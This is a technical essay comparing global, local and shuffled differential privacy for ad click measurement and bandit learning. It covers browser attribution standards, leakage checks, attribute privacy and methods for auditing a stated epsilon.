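Global and local differential privacy can differ greatly in accuracy at the same ε, because the global method adds noise to the combined result and the local method adds it to each person's report. The gap is widest for small audiences and rare clicks. Much of this gap disappears if people trust someone other than the platform to combine their reports.

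### Counting clicks

In the running example, 312 of 10,000 people click an ad. Under global privacy, the platform adds Laplace noise once, to the total. The noise has a standard deviation of √2/ε, which is about 1.4 clicks at ε = 1. If each device randomizes its own report instead, the standard deviation of the platform's estimate is

√n · e^(ε/2) / (e^ε − 1),

where *n* is the number of people. That comes to about 96 clicks, or 68 times as much.

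The local error grows with the square root of *n* because each device makes its own random error, typically about 0.96 of a click after the platform's correction, and these errors partly cancel when added. The variance of the total, which is its average squared error, is the sum of the individual variances. For 10,000 devices, this is about 0.92 × 10,000 = 9,200, so the typical error in the total is the square root of 9,200, or about 96 clicks. Global noise only has to hide one person's contribution, so it stays the same size however many people there are.

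| People | True clicks | Typical error, global | Typical error, local |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 31 | 1.4 | 30 |
| 10,000 | 312 | 1.4 | 96 |
| 1,000,000 | 31,200 | 1.4 | 960 |
| 100,000,000 | 3,120,000 | 1.4 | 9,600 |

The local error as a share of the total falls from nearly 100% to 0.3%. Local privacy is therefore accurate enough for a company counting something across 100 million devices, but usually not for an advertiser who wants results for women aged 25 to 34 in one town.

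A larger ε reduces the error but removes much of the protection. At ε = 3, the local error for 10,000 people is about 23 clicks, but a single reported click raises the platform's estimate of the probability that a person belongs to the sensitive group from 4% to 17%. At ε = 1, a reported click raises it to 5.8%.

The gap is smaller if the platform wants to predict how often people will click in future rather than count how many clicked this time. Even an exact count gives only an estimate of the future click rate, because another 10,000 people with the same tastes would produce a slightly different number of clicks, typically 17 more or fewer. Global noise of 1.4 clicks adds almost nothing to that uncertainty. Local noise is still much larger than this variation, so the platform needs about 31 times as many people to estimate the click rate as well as it could with global noise.

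### Learning which ad is better

In Gajane and colleagues' simplified guarantee for a bandit algorithm that learns from randomized clicks, local privacy multiplies regret by about 401 at ε = 0.1, 4.7 at ε = 1 and 1.2 at ε = 3. These factors are accurate only for rewards that arrive about half the time, so the small increases at ordinary values of ε may not apply to other reward rates.

Suppose one ad has a click rate of 2% and another 3%. Without noise, each showing of the weaker ad provides evidence of kl(0.02, 0.03), or about 0.00194. At ε = 1, devices report clicks on the two ads at rates of 27.8% and 28.3%, and the evidence per showing falls to 0.0000528. The platform therefore needs about 37 times as many showings of the weaker ad, and regret rises by the same factor.

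Two effects produce the factor of 37. Randomization shrinks the visible gap between the ads from 1 percentage point to 0.46, which accounts for the factor of 4.7. It also raises the variance about 7.9 times. Real clicks are rare, so a count of them varies little, but more than a quarter of the randomized reports record a click. Multiplying 4.7 by 7.9 gives about 37. Gajane and colleagues' simulations used arms that paid off 80% and 90% of the time, for which the same calculation gives a penalty of only about 9.

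The 2025 bound from Azize and colleagues gives the corresponding expected loss of clicks under global privacy. For these two ads, that loss is no higher at ε = 1 than without privacy. The table applies both bounds to a million showings. Always showing the better ad would earn 30,000 clicks, and the expected loss without privacy is about 71 clicks.

| ε | Simplified local factor | Exact local factor | Clicks lost, local | Clicks lost, global |
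|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 401 | 3,900 | Near 5,000, as with guessing | 161 |
| 1 | 4.7 | 37 | 2,600 | 71 |
| 3 | 1.2 | 3.1 | 220 | 71 |

At ε = 0.1, the local formula gives a loss of more than 270,000 clicks, but always showing the worse ad would lose only 10,000. The algorithm cannot learn enough in a million showings to do much better than choosing at random.

These formulas describe the long run, but real campaigns are often short. If a platform divides 10,000 showings equally between the two ads under local privacy at ε = 1, the typical error in the gap it measures is about 2 percentage points, twice the true gap. Over 100 million showings, the local loss at ε = 1 is about 3,500 clicks out of 3 million, or 0.1%, compared with 9% over a million showings. A platform with a few long-running ads could accept a 0.1% loss, but one that receives thousands of new ads a day would mostly show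 ads it knows little about.

### Learning which ad suits which person

For personalised ads, researchers have greatly slowed the growth of regret under local privacy as the number of rounds *T* increases. In 2020, the best general guarantee for linear contextual bandits was that regret would grow no faster than T^(3/4). Chen, Li and colleagues recount how later algorithms reached √T, but with drawbacks. One from 2021 required people's features to be so varied that the algorithm would learn about every combination without deliberate exploration. A 2024 algorithm dropped that condition, but its regret grew exponentially with the number of features.

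Chen and Rakhlin removed both drawbacks in 2025. With *d* features, their bound is about √(d³T)/ε, and no locally private algorithm can do better than about √(d²T)/ε. But their algorithm takes at least exponential time to run. Chen, Li and colleagues then found an efficient algorithm with a bound of √(d⁵T)/ε for visitors who arrive at random.

That efficient algorithm may not help a real platform much. Ignoring constants and logarithms, its guarantee beats the one from 2020 only when *T* is larger than d⁷. That means 10 million rounds with 10 features and 100 trillion with 100 features, which is more than any advertiser is likely to need. These are worst-case guarantees, so the algorithm may do better in practice.

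Joint differential privacy adds much less loss than local privacy. In the algorithm from Chen, Li and colleagues, the loss added by joint privacy does not grow with the number of rounds, *T*. Under local privacy, the added loss grows with √*T*, so running a hundred times as many rounds makes it ten times larger.

Hiding the context is expensive even when it is very simple. *Improved regret bounds in tabular RL under local differential privacy* considers a platform that sorts people into S groups and chooses among A ads. The smallest worst-case regret over T rounds is about

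√( max(S, e^ε + 1) · S · A · T · (e^ε + 1) ) / (e^ε − 1),

up to a constant and a slowly growing factor, and never more than T. Without privacy it is about √(SAT). When ε is small, privacy therefore multiplies regret by √S/ε. The 1/ε is the cost of noise in the clicks, and the √S is the extra cost of not knowing which group each noisy click came from.

At ε = 1 with 100 groups, the formula gives about 11 times the regret of a platform without privacy. If the platform could see each person's group and only the clicks were noisy, it could run a separate bandit for each group, and the factor would be about 2.2. Hiding the group therefore requires roughly 27 times as many showings to reach the same average loss, but fewer than three times as many with 10 groups. A designer who wants to hide the context should start with a few broad groups, even though the ads will then fit each person less well.

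### Shuffling

In the shuffle model, each device adds a little noise and sends its report to an intermediary called a shuffler. The shuffler removes names and network addresses, collects a large batch, and passes the reports to the platform in random order. Each person's report is hidden mainly among other people's, so it needs less noise of its own.

Suppose the 10,000 devices in the example each misreport only 0.4% of the time. After shuffling, the platform learns only how many reports say "click". About 40 reports are false, and the platform can't tell which. Even if an observer knows what 9,999 people did, the uncertain number of false reports hides what the last person did. By the binomial distribution, the total satisfies the global definition with ε = 1 and a δ below one in a million. The typical error is about 6 clicks, compared with 1.4 under global privacy and 96 under local privacy.

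This protection depends on the shuffler's honesty. If the shuffler secretly gives the platform the reports with names attached, only its own noise protects each report, which at 0.4% corresponds to a local ε of about 5.5. A reported click would then raise the platform's estimate of membership to about 35%, almost the 38% it gets from a true click. A cautious designer can reduce this dependence by having devices add more noise.

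Shuffling can also support learning. Sarmasarkar describes an algorithm for personalised ads whose regret grows as √(T/ε) when visitors arrive at random, ignoring logarithmic factors and the number of features. Reducing ε from 1 to 0.1 therefore multiplies the bound by about 3.2, whereas the local bounds grow tenfold. An earlier shuffle algorithm, from 2022, had regret that grew faster, as T^(3/5), but it allowed visitors to arrive in any order.

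A platform using this method has to learn in batches, because a shuffler can't hide anything if it has only one report to mix. Sarmasarkar's algorithm fixes the length of each batch in advance and doesn't change its rule for choosing ads within a batch. A long campaign needs only a handful of batches, but the platform can't react to a click until the batch ends. The regret is also about √(d/ε) times what it would be without privacy, where d is the number of features. With 100 features and ε = 1, that is a factor of about 10.

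### Secure aggregation and trusted hardware

With secure aggregation, the parties that add up the clicks cannot see any individual click. The simplest version uses two operators. A device that has recorded one click picks a random number, say 583, and sends 583 to one operator and −582 to the other. Each operator adds up the numbers it receives from all the devices, and the sum of the two totals is the number of clicks. In practice, devices use arithmetic that wraps around at a fixed large number, so neither number on its own reveals anything about the click.

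The operators add noise to the total before releasing it. They need only as much noise as a trusted platform would, so the error at ε = 1 is again about 1.4 clicks. *Attribution Level 1* (2026), a draft from the World Wide Web Consortium, the web's standards body, describes a system with two operators. Individual reports stay secret as long as at least one operator is honest, but if the two collude, they can reconstruct every report. Either one alone can also falsify the total, so an advertiser has to trust both to compute it correctly.

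A dishonest device could report a million clicks instead of one, and encryption would hide the false count. The W3C design therefore requires each device to attach a cryptographic proof that its contribution is below a limit. The proof works only for limits that are powers of two, so a device can sometimes contribute almost twice the intended maximum.

Trusted hardware does the same job with one operator. A secure enclave is a sealed part of a processor that runs a known program and keeps the machine's owner from reading the data inside. Devices encrypt their clicks so that only the enclave can decrypt them, and the program releases a noisy total. People have to trust the company that made the chip and whoever checked the program. They also have to trust that nobody can deduce the data from outside signs such as the program's running time.

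Either method could also be used to choose ads. The algorithms from Azize and colleagues need only one noisy click total for each batch of showings. If an aggregation service provided those totals, the platform would have the same regret as under global privacy, 71 clicks at ε = 1 for the two ads above. This follows from combining the two designs, but a real system would face problems that the formula ignores, such as lost reports. The privacy protection would also fail if clicks still passed through the platform's links. Even so, a platform that only compares ads has little reason to collect raw clicks.

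### Learning on the device

A device can also learn from its owner's clicks and send nothing to anyone. This protects people from the platform completely, but the device learns slowly. Someone who sees 100 ads a month and clicks 3% of them provides only three clicks, far too few to compare dozens of ads.

Malekzadeh, Athanasakis and colleagues (2019), in *Privacy-Preserving Bandits*, combined on-device learning with shuffling to solve this problem. It works as follows:

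1. A bandit algorithm on the device chooses items for its owner and learns from the results.
2. After some interactions, the device decides at random, with probability ½, whether to share one of them.
3. If it shares, it replaces the person's exact context with a code that many similar people have, and sends the code, the item and whether the person responded.
4. A shuffler in a secure enclave removes identifying details, mixes the reports, and deletes any whose code appears fewer than 10 times in the batch.
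5. A server trains a model on the remaining reports and sends it to devices as a starting point.

The researchers calculate that a sharing probability of ½ gives ε = ln 2, or about 0.693. They compared private sharing, sharing without privacy, and no sharing. With simulated users, sharing more than doubled devices' rewards compared with learning alone. In two data-labelling tests, private sharing lowered accuracy by 2.6% for videos and 3.6% for texts compared with sharing without privacy.

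The third test used seven days of traffic from the advertising company Criteo, with 3,000 simulated devices and 40 product categories. The private version had a click-through rate 0.0025 higher than the version without privacy, but this does not show that noise improves ads, because the private version also used broad codes while the other used detailed contexts. A bandit with little data often learns faster from a simpler description. A fair test would have given both versions the same codes. The simulation also counted a success whenever the algorithm picked the category that Criteo had shown, so it measured agreement with Criteo's earlier choices rather than whether people would have clicked.

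The privacy guarantee is also weaker than ε = 0.693 suggests. The proof covers only the context, and devices send the click unchanged. If an observer knows that only one person with a certain code could have clicked an ad, a report of a click with that code reveals that this person did. The guarantee also depends on δ, which shrinks as more people share each code. Malekzadeh and colleagues give no value for δ and acknowledge that their datasets had too few users for some settings. With a minimum of 10 reports per code, their formula would give a δ of about 8% if its unspecified constant were 1, but an acceptable value for 3,000 people is far below 0.03%. The experiment shows that devices benefit from learning together, but it is not good evidence of how much strong privacy reduces performance.

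### Measuring ads in the browser

Browser makers have tried both kinds of noise on real advertising data. They wanted to let advertisers count purchases that followed an ad without tracking people from site to site. Google's Attribution Reporting API, a set of functions that websites could call in Chrome, offered two kinds of report.

An event-level report linked one ad click or view to a small amount of information about what the person did later. The browser sometimes added local-style noise by replacing the true report with a random one. Chrome's default of ε = 14 made this very rare. For a yes-or-no answer, randomized response at that level would change fewer than one report in a million. Because the reports were almost always true, they were useful for training models, but the noise gave each person hardly any protection.

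For summary reports, Google added noise centrally. The browser encrypted each person's contribution, and a service running on trusted hardware summed many contributions and added noise to the totals. Advertisers got fairly accurate counts for large groups but no individual records.

Google has since given up both. In October 2025, *Update on Plans for Privacy Sandbox Technologies* (Chavez, 2025) announced that Google would retire the API in Chrome and Android, along with most of its other privacy proposals for advertising, citing low adoption. Google now supports the shared standard that W3C is drafting. According to Hogan and colleagues, the W3C work has also replaced Apple's own design, Private Attribution Measurement, and an earlier joint proposal from Meta and Mozilla.

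The W3C draft of 10 September 2026, edited by people from Google, Meta and Mozilla, keeps only the central kind of noise. Its system works like this:

1. When a person sees or clicks an ad, the site asks the browser to store a note of it on the device.
2. If the person later buys something, the shop asks the browser for a report.
3. The browser looks for matching ads, fills in a small table that credits them with the purchase, and encrypts it.
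4. It subtracts the ε that the shop requested from that shop's budget for each week in which the matching ads appeared. Once a week's budget runs out, the browser ignores that week's ads.
5. The shop sends many encrypted reports to an aggregation service, which adds them up and returns a noisy total.

The browser returns a valid encrypted report even if it found no ad or the person has switched the system off, so the shop can't learn either fact from the reply. W3C rejects adding noise to individual reports because getting equally useful results would require weaker privacy or much larger groups. The draft describes local noise as growing in proportion to the number of reports, which is true of the variance, but the typical error grows only with the square root of that number, as in the counting example.

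The guarantee weakens over time because the budget renews every week. Each shop has its own budget, so at ε = 1 per week, a single shop can use up to ε = 52 over a year. Browsers can also set a limit across all sites, but W3C concludes that this limit has to be so high that it offers no meaningful protection on its own. W3C also calls the choice of one week largely arbitrary.

This system protects the link between a click on the platform that shows the ad and a purchase on the shop's site. The platform can still record who clicked on its own site, and the shop still knows who bought something. The system therefore complements the protections for click feedback but can't replace them.

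The standard is also unfinished. The draft still lists one setting for grouping reports as "TBD", and *Distributed Aggregation Protocol (DAP) Extensions for the Attribution API* (Thomson, 2026) proposes changes that the aggregation protocol needs before browsers can use it this way. Digiday's *W3C Attribution API prompts debate over the future of web measurement* reports that the draft is open for wide review and that Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla are contributing. James Rosewell of the industry group Movement for an Open Web objects that the design would give browser makers too much influence over how advertisers measure results. Aram Zucker-Scharff, who co-chairs the W3C group, answers suspicions that this is Google's old project under a new name by pointing out that the work began earlier and takes place in public.

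Rosewell's objection is about competition, but it also matters for privacy. People who use such a system have to trust the browser to keep the budget and encrypt the reports, and Google both makes Chrome and sells ads.

### Choosing a design

A designer should first judge how much harm exposure could do, then look for the most accurate design that people have good reason to trust. The table gives the typical error in the running example's total at ε = 1, with a small δ for shuffling. Every design except global noise also requires people to trust the software on their own device.

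| Situation | Design | Whom people must trust | Typical error in 312 clicks |
|---|---|---|---|
| The clicks reveal little, and outsiders can check what the platform keeps | Global noise | The platform | 1.4 |
| The platform needs only totals, and two independent organisations can add them up | Secure aggregation | At least one of the two organisations | 1.4 |
| The platform needs only totals, and only one organisation can add them up | Trusted hardware | The chip's maker and those who checked the program | 1.4 |
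| The platform needs separate reports to train a model but can wait for batches | Shuffling | The shuffler | 6 |
| Exposure could do serious harm, and the audience is very large | Randomized clicks | Nobody beyond the device | 96 |
| Exposure could do serious harm, and the audience is small | Learning on the device, or choosing ads by the page alone, with no click reports | Nobody beyond the device | No total |

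## Checking what still leaks

A system can satisfy local or global differential privacy and still reveal a person's sensitive attributes. Averaging many reports can cancel out the noise, information can leak through a channel that has no noise added, and accurate statistics about an audience can reveal what its members have in common. The software may also add less noise than documented. An evaluator can test for each of these problems.

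### A hundred ads on one subject

In the running example, one randomized report at ε = 1 raises the platform's estimated probability that a person belongs to the sensitive group from 4% to at most 5.8%. Suppose a member sees 100 similar ads, and the device adds fresh noise to each click.

A member's device reports a click with probability 0.408, and a non-member's with probability 0.278. By Bayes' rule, each "click" report multiplies the odds of membership by 0.408 / 0.278, or 1.47, and each "no click" report multiplies them by 0.592 / 0.722, or 0.82. In logarithms, a "click" adds 0.382 and a "no click" subtracts 0.198. For a member, the average change per report is therefore

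0.408 × 0.382 − 0.592 × 0.198 ≈ 0.0386.

This is the average log-likelihood ratio per report. Over 100 reports it adds up to 3.86, which multiplies the odds by e^3.86, or about 48. The odds rise from 1:24 to about 2:1, a probability of 67%.

The same calculation for true clicks, with rates of 30% and 2%, gives 0.577 per ad. The noise slows the platform's inference about fifteenfold but does not stop it.

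| Similar ads seen | Typical estimate for a member, randomized clicks | Typical estimate for a member, true clicks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.2% | 6.9% |
| 10 | 5.8% | 93% |
| 50 | 22% | over 99.99% |
| 100 | 67% | over 99.99% |
| 200 | 99% | over 99.99% |

After 100 ads, the estimate would be above 97% for about one member in six but below 10% for about one in seven. For a typical non-member, it would fall to about 0.1%. The calculation assumes that clicks are independent once membership is known. If some members never click such ads, the platform learns less about them.

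Each report here meets its own privacy guarantee, but by composition the whole series has an ε of 100. To check for this leak, an evaluator multiplies the ε of one report by the maximum number of reports a device can send in a year. The system fails the check if there is no maximum, or if the limit resets every week or month and nobody states the yearly total.

### Budgets and reused noise

A per-person budget fixes the total ε in advance, but accuracy depends heavily on how the device uses it. Suppose each of the 10,000 people sees 100 ads and has a total budget of ε = 1. If the device splits the budget evenly, each report gets ε = 0.01, and the platform's estimate of the overall click rate is typically off by 10 percentage points. If the device instead picks one of the 100 ads at random and reports only whether the person clicked it, at ε = 1, the typical error is about 1 percentage point.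 Both methods give the same protection. Even the smaller error is large compared with the true click rate of about 3%, and the device has to stop reporting once it has used up the budget.

Reusing noise lets a device answer the same question indefinitely. Erlingsson, Pihur and Korolova (2014), in *RAPPOR*, describe a system that Google used to collect statistics from Chrome users who had opted in. It randomizes each answer twice:

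1. The first time a device reports a value, it draws a noisy version and stores it. This is the permanent response, which the device uses from then on in place of the truth.
2. For each report, the device randomizes the stored version again and sends the result.

A platform that collects enough reports can work out the stored answer, but not whether that answer is true. The second step keeps a long stored answer from serving as a tracking number. In Chrome, about 14 million people sent daily reports about settings such as their homepage. With the published parameters, ε was 0.53 for one report and about 2.04 for any number of reports on the same value.

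Erlingsson and colleagues show that repeated answers can reveal the truth if a device doesn't store and reuse its randomized answer. If it gives the true answer 75% of the time and 75 of its 100 answers to the same question are "yes", the chance that the true answer is "no" is about 1 in 10²⁴.

Reusing noise works only for facts that stay the same, and clicks vary from ad to ad. Suppose a device stored one noisy answer for "click" and another for "no click", each at ε = 1, and used them for every ad without the second step. On 53% of devices, both stored answers would be true, so the device would send its owner's exact clicks. On another 7%, both would be false, and the platform could spot the reversal because hardly anyone clicks most of the ads they see. In total, about six in ten people would have no protection.

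The device should instead store its answer to one question about a lasting fact, such as whether its owner clicked more than 10 of the first 100 ads on a subject. Nearly all members would have clicked that many, and almost no one else would have. Even so, a stored answer at ε = 1 could not raise the platform's estimate of the probability that the owner is a member above 10.2%, however often the platform asked.

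Erlingsson and colleagues point out other limits to the protection a stored answer gives. A person with two devices or accounts may have two stored answers, which doubles ε. The company running the system can also start a new collection on the same subject and get a new answer. For values that change quickly, they recommend using a small part of the privacy budget for each report. *Frequency Estimation of Evolving Data Under Local Differential Privacy* (2022) describes later systems that also store a noisy answer and either send it unchanged or randomize it again.

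An evaluator can test whether a device reuses its noise by giving it a fixed history and asking it the same question thousands of times. If the average of the answers reveals the true answer, the device is adding fresh noise each time and fails the test. The evaluator should then reinstall the app and log in on a second device. The test also fails if either step produces a new stored answer.

### Traces outside the report

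Randomized response changes only the report. A click still opens the advertiser's page, and that visit leaves records elsewhere.

| Trace | Who can see it | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| A link that goes through the platform's server | Platform | The device contacts the platform only after a real click |
| The platform's tracking code on the advertiser's page | Platform | The page sends the platform a cookie or account identifier |
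| A campaign tag in the link, followed by a login or order | Advertiser | The tag ends up in the customer's record |
| The address of the site visited | Internet provider or workplace network | The site's name alone suggests the trait |
| A payment | Bank or card company | The statement names a sensitive seller |
| The time of the report | Platform | The report leaves the device just after a click |

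An evaluator can look for these traces by showing the same ad on two identical test devices, clicking it on only one, and recording all their network traffic. The click should affect only the traffic from the visit to the advertiser and the randomized answer. The test misses payment records and anything the advertiser later sends the platform, such as a list of customers, so the evaluator also has to ask about those.

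The platform's tracking code can undo the protection by revealing true clicks. One true click again raises the platform's estimate to 38%, and the platform learns as much from unrandomized records of about seven ads as from 100 randomized reports. Erlingsson and colleagues warn that timestamps and identifiers that link reports can harm privacy more than the collected data do.

Global differential privacy has the same weakness. The platform may report a noisy total of 315 clicks, but an advertiser who tags its links can count 312 visits to its own site. Near and Darais state the general rule in their draft for NIST that adding noise to one release does not reduce the risks of another release made from the same data without noise. The noise still limits what the report itself reveals, but it gives little protection against an advertiser who has the exact count.

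### What a campaign reveals about its audience

Even with no stray traces, an advertiser can learn something from how an audience responds. Hogan and colleagues argue that this leak is unavoidable because advertisers expect to use the results for market research. For the same reason, protecting ad selection and the measurement of results separately does not make the whole system private, even if each part is well designed.

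In their meal-kit example, a person's own device could choose the ads, so that no company learns who is in the audience of "busy people looking for a convenient meal", and a separate service could add noise to the sales figures. Both measures protect every individual, but if the ad with a toddler leads to clearly more sales than the ad without one, the advertiser still learns that the audience probably includes many parents. It can then target busy parents and test whether they prefer healthy meals, learning a little more about a narrower group each time.

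Their proof covers any advertising system that meets four minimal conditions:

- People are more likely to see ads aimed at people like them.
- People are more likely to respond to ads that resemble them.
- The system tends to credit a purchase to the ad that caused it.
- A statistical test on the noisy report usually gives the same result as on the exact figures.

The proof then sets up a guessing game. A coin toss decides whether the audience comes from a population with the true mix of traits or one with the mix the advertiser expected. The advertiser sees only the result of a test on the campaign's report and has to guess which population it was.

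Suppose that with exact reports, an audience of *n* people lets the advertiser guess correctly at least 83% of the time. Hogan and colleagues prove that in a private system with ε below 1, the advertiser can guess correctly at least 77% of the time with an audience smaller than

(100n / ε) × (accuracy of ordinary targeting / accuracy of private targeting).

If 1,000 people were enough before, then at most 400,000 are needed at ε = 0.5 with targeting half as accurate. In the simulations, the gap narrowed as campaigns grew because the noise mattered less, so large advertisers lose less to differential privacy than small ones do.

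The theorem shows that some attribute of the audience leaks, not that private advertising is impossible. The leaked attribute may be no more sensitive than a taste for quick meals. The last step of the proof also counts an attribute as protected only if the report does not depend at all on how common the attribute is, whereas the formal definition allows a limited dependence. At a limit of ε = 1, an observer could guess correctly at most 73% of the time, so an advertiser who is right 77% of the time slightly exceeds what that limit allows. The theorem thus rules out strong protection of every attribute in large campaigns, but not every weaker degree of protection.

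### Is a fact about a group a breach of privacy?

Defenders of differential privacy reply that this is not a leak as they define it. Karmitsa and colleagues note that, as with the study of smoking and lung disease, any harm from the finding does not depend on whether a particular person took part. Near and Darais add that an older goal, to stop anyone from making more confident inferences about a person, is generally impossible to meet while using statistics to gain scientific knowledge.

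This reply is convincing for smoking, where the finding applies to millions of people who were never in the study. It is weaker for a custom audience, which an advertiser can build from a list of identifiable people, such as its own mailing list. Hogan and colleagues give the example of a science fiction book club whose members have an unusually high rate of cancer. That finding is about the health of those particular people, since science fiction does not cause cancer.

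In the running example, suppose an advertiser uploads a list of 200 customers and shows them the first ad. About 6 will click if 4% of them belong to the sensitive group, and about 32 will click if half of them do. Noise at ε = 1 typically shifts the total by 1.4 clicks, and random variation in who clicks shifts it by about 5. An advertiser that sees a reported total of 32 can therefore infer that roughly half the list belongs to the group, give or take 9 percentage points. Its estimate of the probability that each named customer belongs to the group rises from 4% to about 50%.

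The report satisfies differential privacy with ε = 1, since replacing any one customer would barely change it. No single customer could have prevented the inference by staying out of the data, though there would have been nothing to learn if all 200 had stayed out. If all 200 are replaced, differential privacy guarantees only that the probability of any given report changes by at most a factor of e^200, which is no limit in practice.

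With a list of 20 people, the same comparison is between about 3 clicks and fewer than 1. Noise and chance each shift the total by about 1.5, so the report is weak evidence. Requiring larger audiences makes it harder to single out one person, but it also makes conclusions about the group more reliable. Gary Howarth of NIST has said that small groups tend to stand out and may need more noise. For a list of named people, the noise would have to hide the whole group's combined contribution.

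The reply is therefore correct about what differential privacy guarantees, but customers on a clinic's mailing list would reasonably object to the result. An evaluator should ask whether the system reports on uploaded lists or on audiences defined by sensitive interests. The system fails this check if it treats those reports exactly like reports on a shoe sale.

### Protecting an attribute of the whole audience

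Attribute privacy, a definition by Zhang and co-workers that Hogan and colleagues recommend, protects a fact about the audience as a whole. Let g(X) be the share of an audience X with a sensitive attribute. For any two sets of values *a* and *b* that this share might fall in, any population θ that the designer considers plausible, and any set S of possible reports, a mechanism M must satisfy

Pr[M(X) ∈ S | g(X) ∈ a, θ] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(X) ∈ S | g(X) ∈ b, θ] + δ.

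The formula resembles ordinary differential privacy, but it compares audiences with different shares of group members, whereas the ordinary definition compares datasets that differ in one person. It therefore requires much more noise. For the list of 200 customers, the expected total is 4 clicks if nobody belongs to the group and 60 if everybody does. To hide the attribute, the noise must mask that difference of 56 clicks, rather than the 1 click needed to hide one person, and this leaves almost no useful information in the report.

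If people with and without a sensitive attribute click an ad equally often, protecting that attribute requires no extra noise. Only campaigns whose clicks would reveal the attribute need it. To apply the definition, a designer has to decide which attributes are sensitive and how they might relate to clicks. If the real relationship is stronger than any the designer considered, the guarantee no longer holds.

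The service that measures results also needs information on whom each campaign targeted. Current designs withhold this information to limit how much data any one party holds. Hogan and colleagues argue that the service therefore cannot distinguish harmful leaks from harmless ones, and they want targeting and measurement designed together.

Contextual integrity, a framework from the philosophy of privacy, helps to decide which attributes to protect. It is a way to judge whether a flow of information fits the setting, based on the type of information, the person it concerns, who sends it, who receives it, and on what terms. In a campaign report, a platform sends an advertiser information about an audience, on the understanding that the report is for measuring how well the ads worked.

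The same fact can be acceptable to use in one context and not in another. In research that Hogan and colleagues cite, people were far less comfortable with divorce lawyers using their relationship status to target ads than with dating services doing so. Most people accept targeting by age or gender, yet US law restricts both kinds of targeting in housing and job ads. Public opinion, platform policies and the law are broadly aligned against targeting ads by health, political beliefs or sexuality.

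Contextual integrity gives no number to test, and people can disagree about what a setting allows. Attribute privacy does give a number, but someone must first decide which attributes are sensitive. A designer could use contextual integrity to list the attributes that need protection, then either apply attribute privacy to reports that depend on them or refuse those reports. Refusing is simpler and, for a small list of named people, loses little useful information, because attribute privacy would have left little in the reports.

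### What to ask about a stated epsilon

A company's stated ε is hard to interpret without further details. Near and Darais list common hazards in their draft, most of which can be turned into questions to ask the company.

| Ask for | Sign of failure |
|---|---|
| The total ε for one person, and the period it covers | The company gives ε only per click, per day or per report |
| The value of δ, and any other privacy measure from which the company converted its ε | δ is close to 1 divided by the number of people |
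| Every other release from the same data | Exact bills, tables or counts go to the same advertiser |
| Who can read the true clicks, and how long the company keeps them | The company presents global privacy as protection against itself |
| The software library that adds the noise | The company wrote its own and nobody outside has tested it |
| Whether advertisers can write their own queries | Running times or error messages depend on one person's data |
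| The reason for collecting each field | No report or ad choice uses the field |

The question about δ matters because some systems track privacy loss with a different measure and convert it to ε at the end. In an example from Near and Darais, the same guarantee converts to ε = 1.45 with δ = 0.01, or to ε = 4.39 with δ = 10⁻²⁰. A company could advertise the smaller ε, even though its δ of 0.01 is a hundred times larger than 1 divided by the number of people in the running example.

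Software can also undermine a correct design. Computers store most numbers with limited precision, so a small amount of noise added to a very large number can disappear in rounding. An analyst might also write a query that runs slowly, or divides by zero and causes an error, only if a particular person is in the data. The analyst then learns for certain from the delay or error that the person is in the data, however noisy the answer is.

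### Auditing the software

An evaluator does not have to take the stated ε on trust. An audit attacks the system many times and calculates how large ε must be for the attack to succeed as often as it does. Arcolezi and Gambs (2023), in *Revealing the True Cost of Locally Differentially Private Protocols*, apply this method to local privacy. For randomized clicks, it works as follows:

1. Run the device's software many times on a click, and as many times on no click.
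2. Guess each input from the output. With randomized response, the best guess is whatever the report says.
3. Let p̂₀ be the share of clicks that the attack guesses to be clicks, and p̂₁ the share of non-clicks that it wrongly guesses to be clicks.
4. Calculate ε̂ = ln((p̂₀ − δ) / p̂₁).

If the software works correctly at ε = 1, the shares are about 73.1% and 26.9%, and ε̂ is about 1. If a bug makes the device report the true value 90% of the time, ε̂ is about 2.2, which disproves the claim.

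Chance affects both shares, so a careful auditor uses the low end of the plausible range for p̂₀ and the high end for p̂₁. For correct software at ε = 1, a typical audit with 1,000 runs on each input then shows with 95% confidence that ε is at least 0.86. With 100,000 runs on each, this lower bound rises to 0.99.

An audit can prove that a system leaks more than its stated ε, but not that it leaks less, because a better attack might succeed more often. Arcolezi and Gambs audited eight local methods at ε = 2. They measured a value close to 2 for the general form of randomized response and lower values for the others, in one case only about a quarter of the stated ε. Either the attacks were too weak, or those methods protect people better than the theory guarantees. They also found a bug in a Python package for local privacy, where the measured ε was higher than the theoretical maximum.

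For global privacy, the auditor needs the platform's help. *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice* (2026) describes the usual procedure. The auditor prepares two datasets that are identical except for one planted record. Each run uses one of the two at random, and the attacker tries to tell from the output whether the record was present. The error rates again give a lower limit on ε. Running a large system thousands of times takes a lot of computation, so some researchers audit from a single run. *Privacy Audit as Bits Transmission* (2025) reports nearly exact results for randomized response this way, including at ε = 4, where an earlier method gave a clearly low estimate.

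An audit has to cover everything a person sends. The system in the 100-ad example would pass an audit of single reports, since each one has an ε of exactly 1. The auditor should simulate one person with 100 clicks and another with none, then run the attack on all 100 reports together. The attack would almost never be wrong. With 1,000 runs for each person and no errors, the audit would show with 95% confidence that ε is at least 5.6. The true total is 100, but this many runs cannot prove a bound higher than 5.6 at that confidence level.
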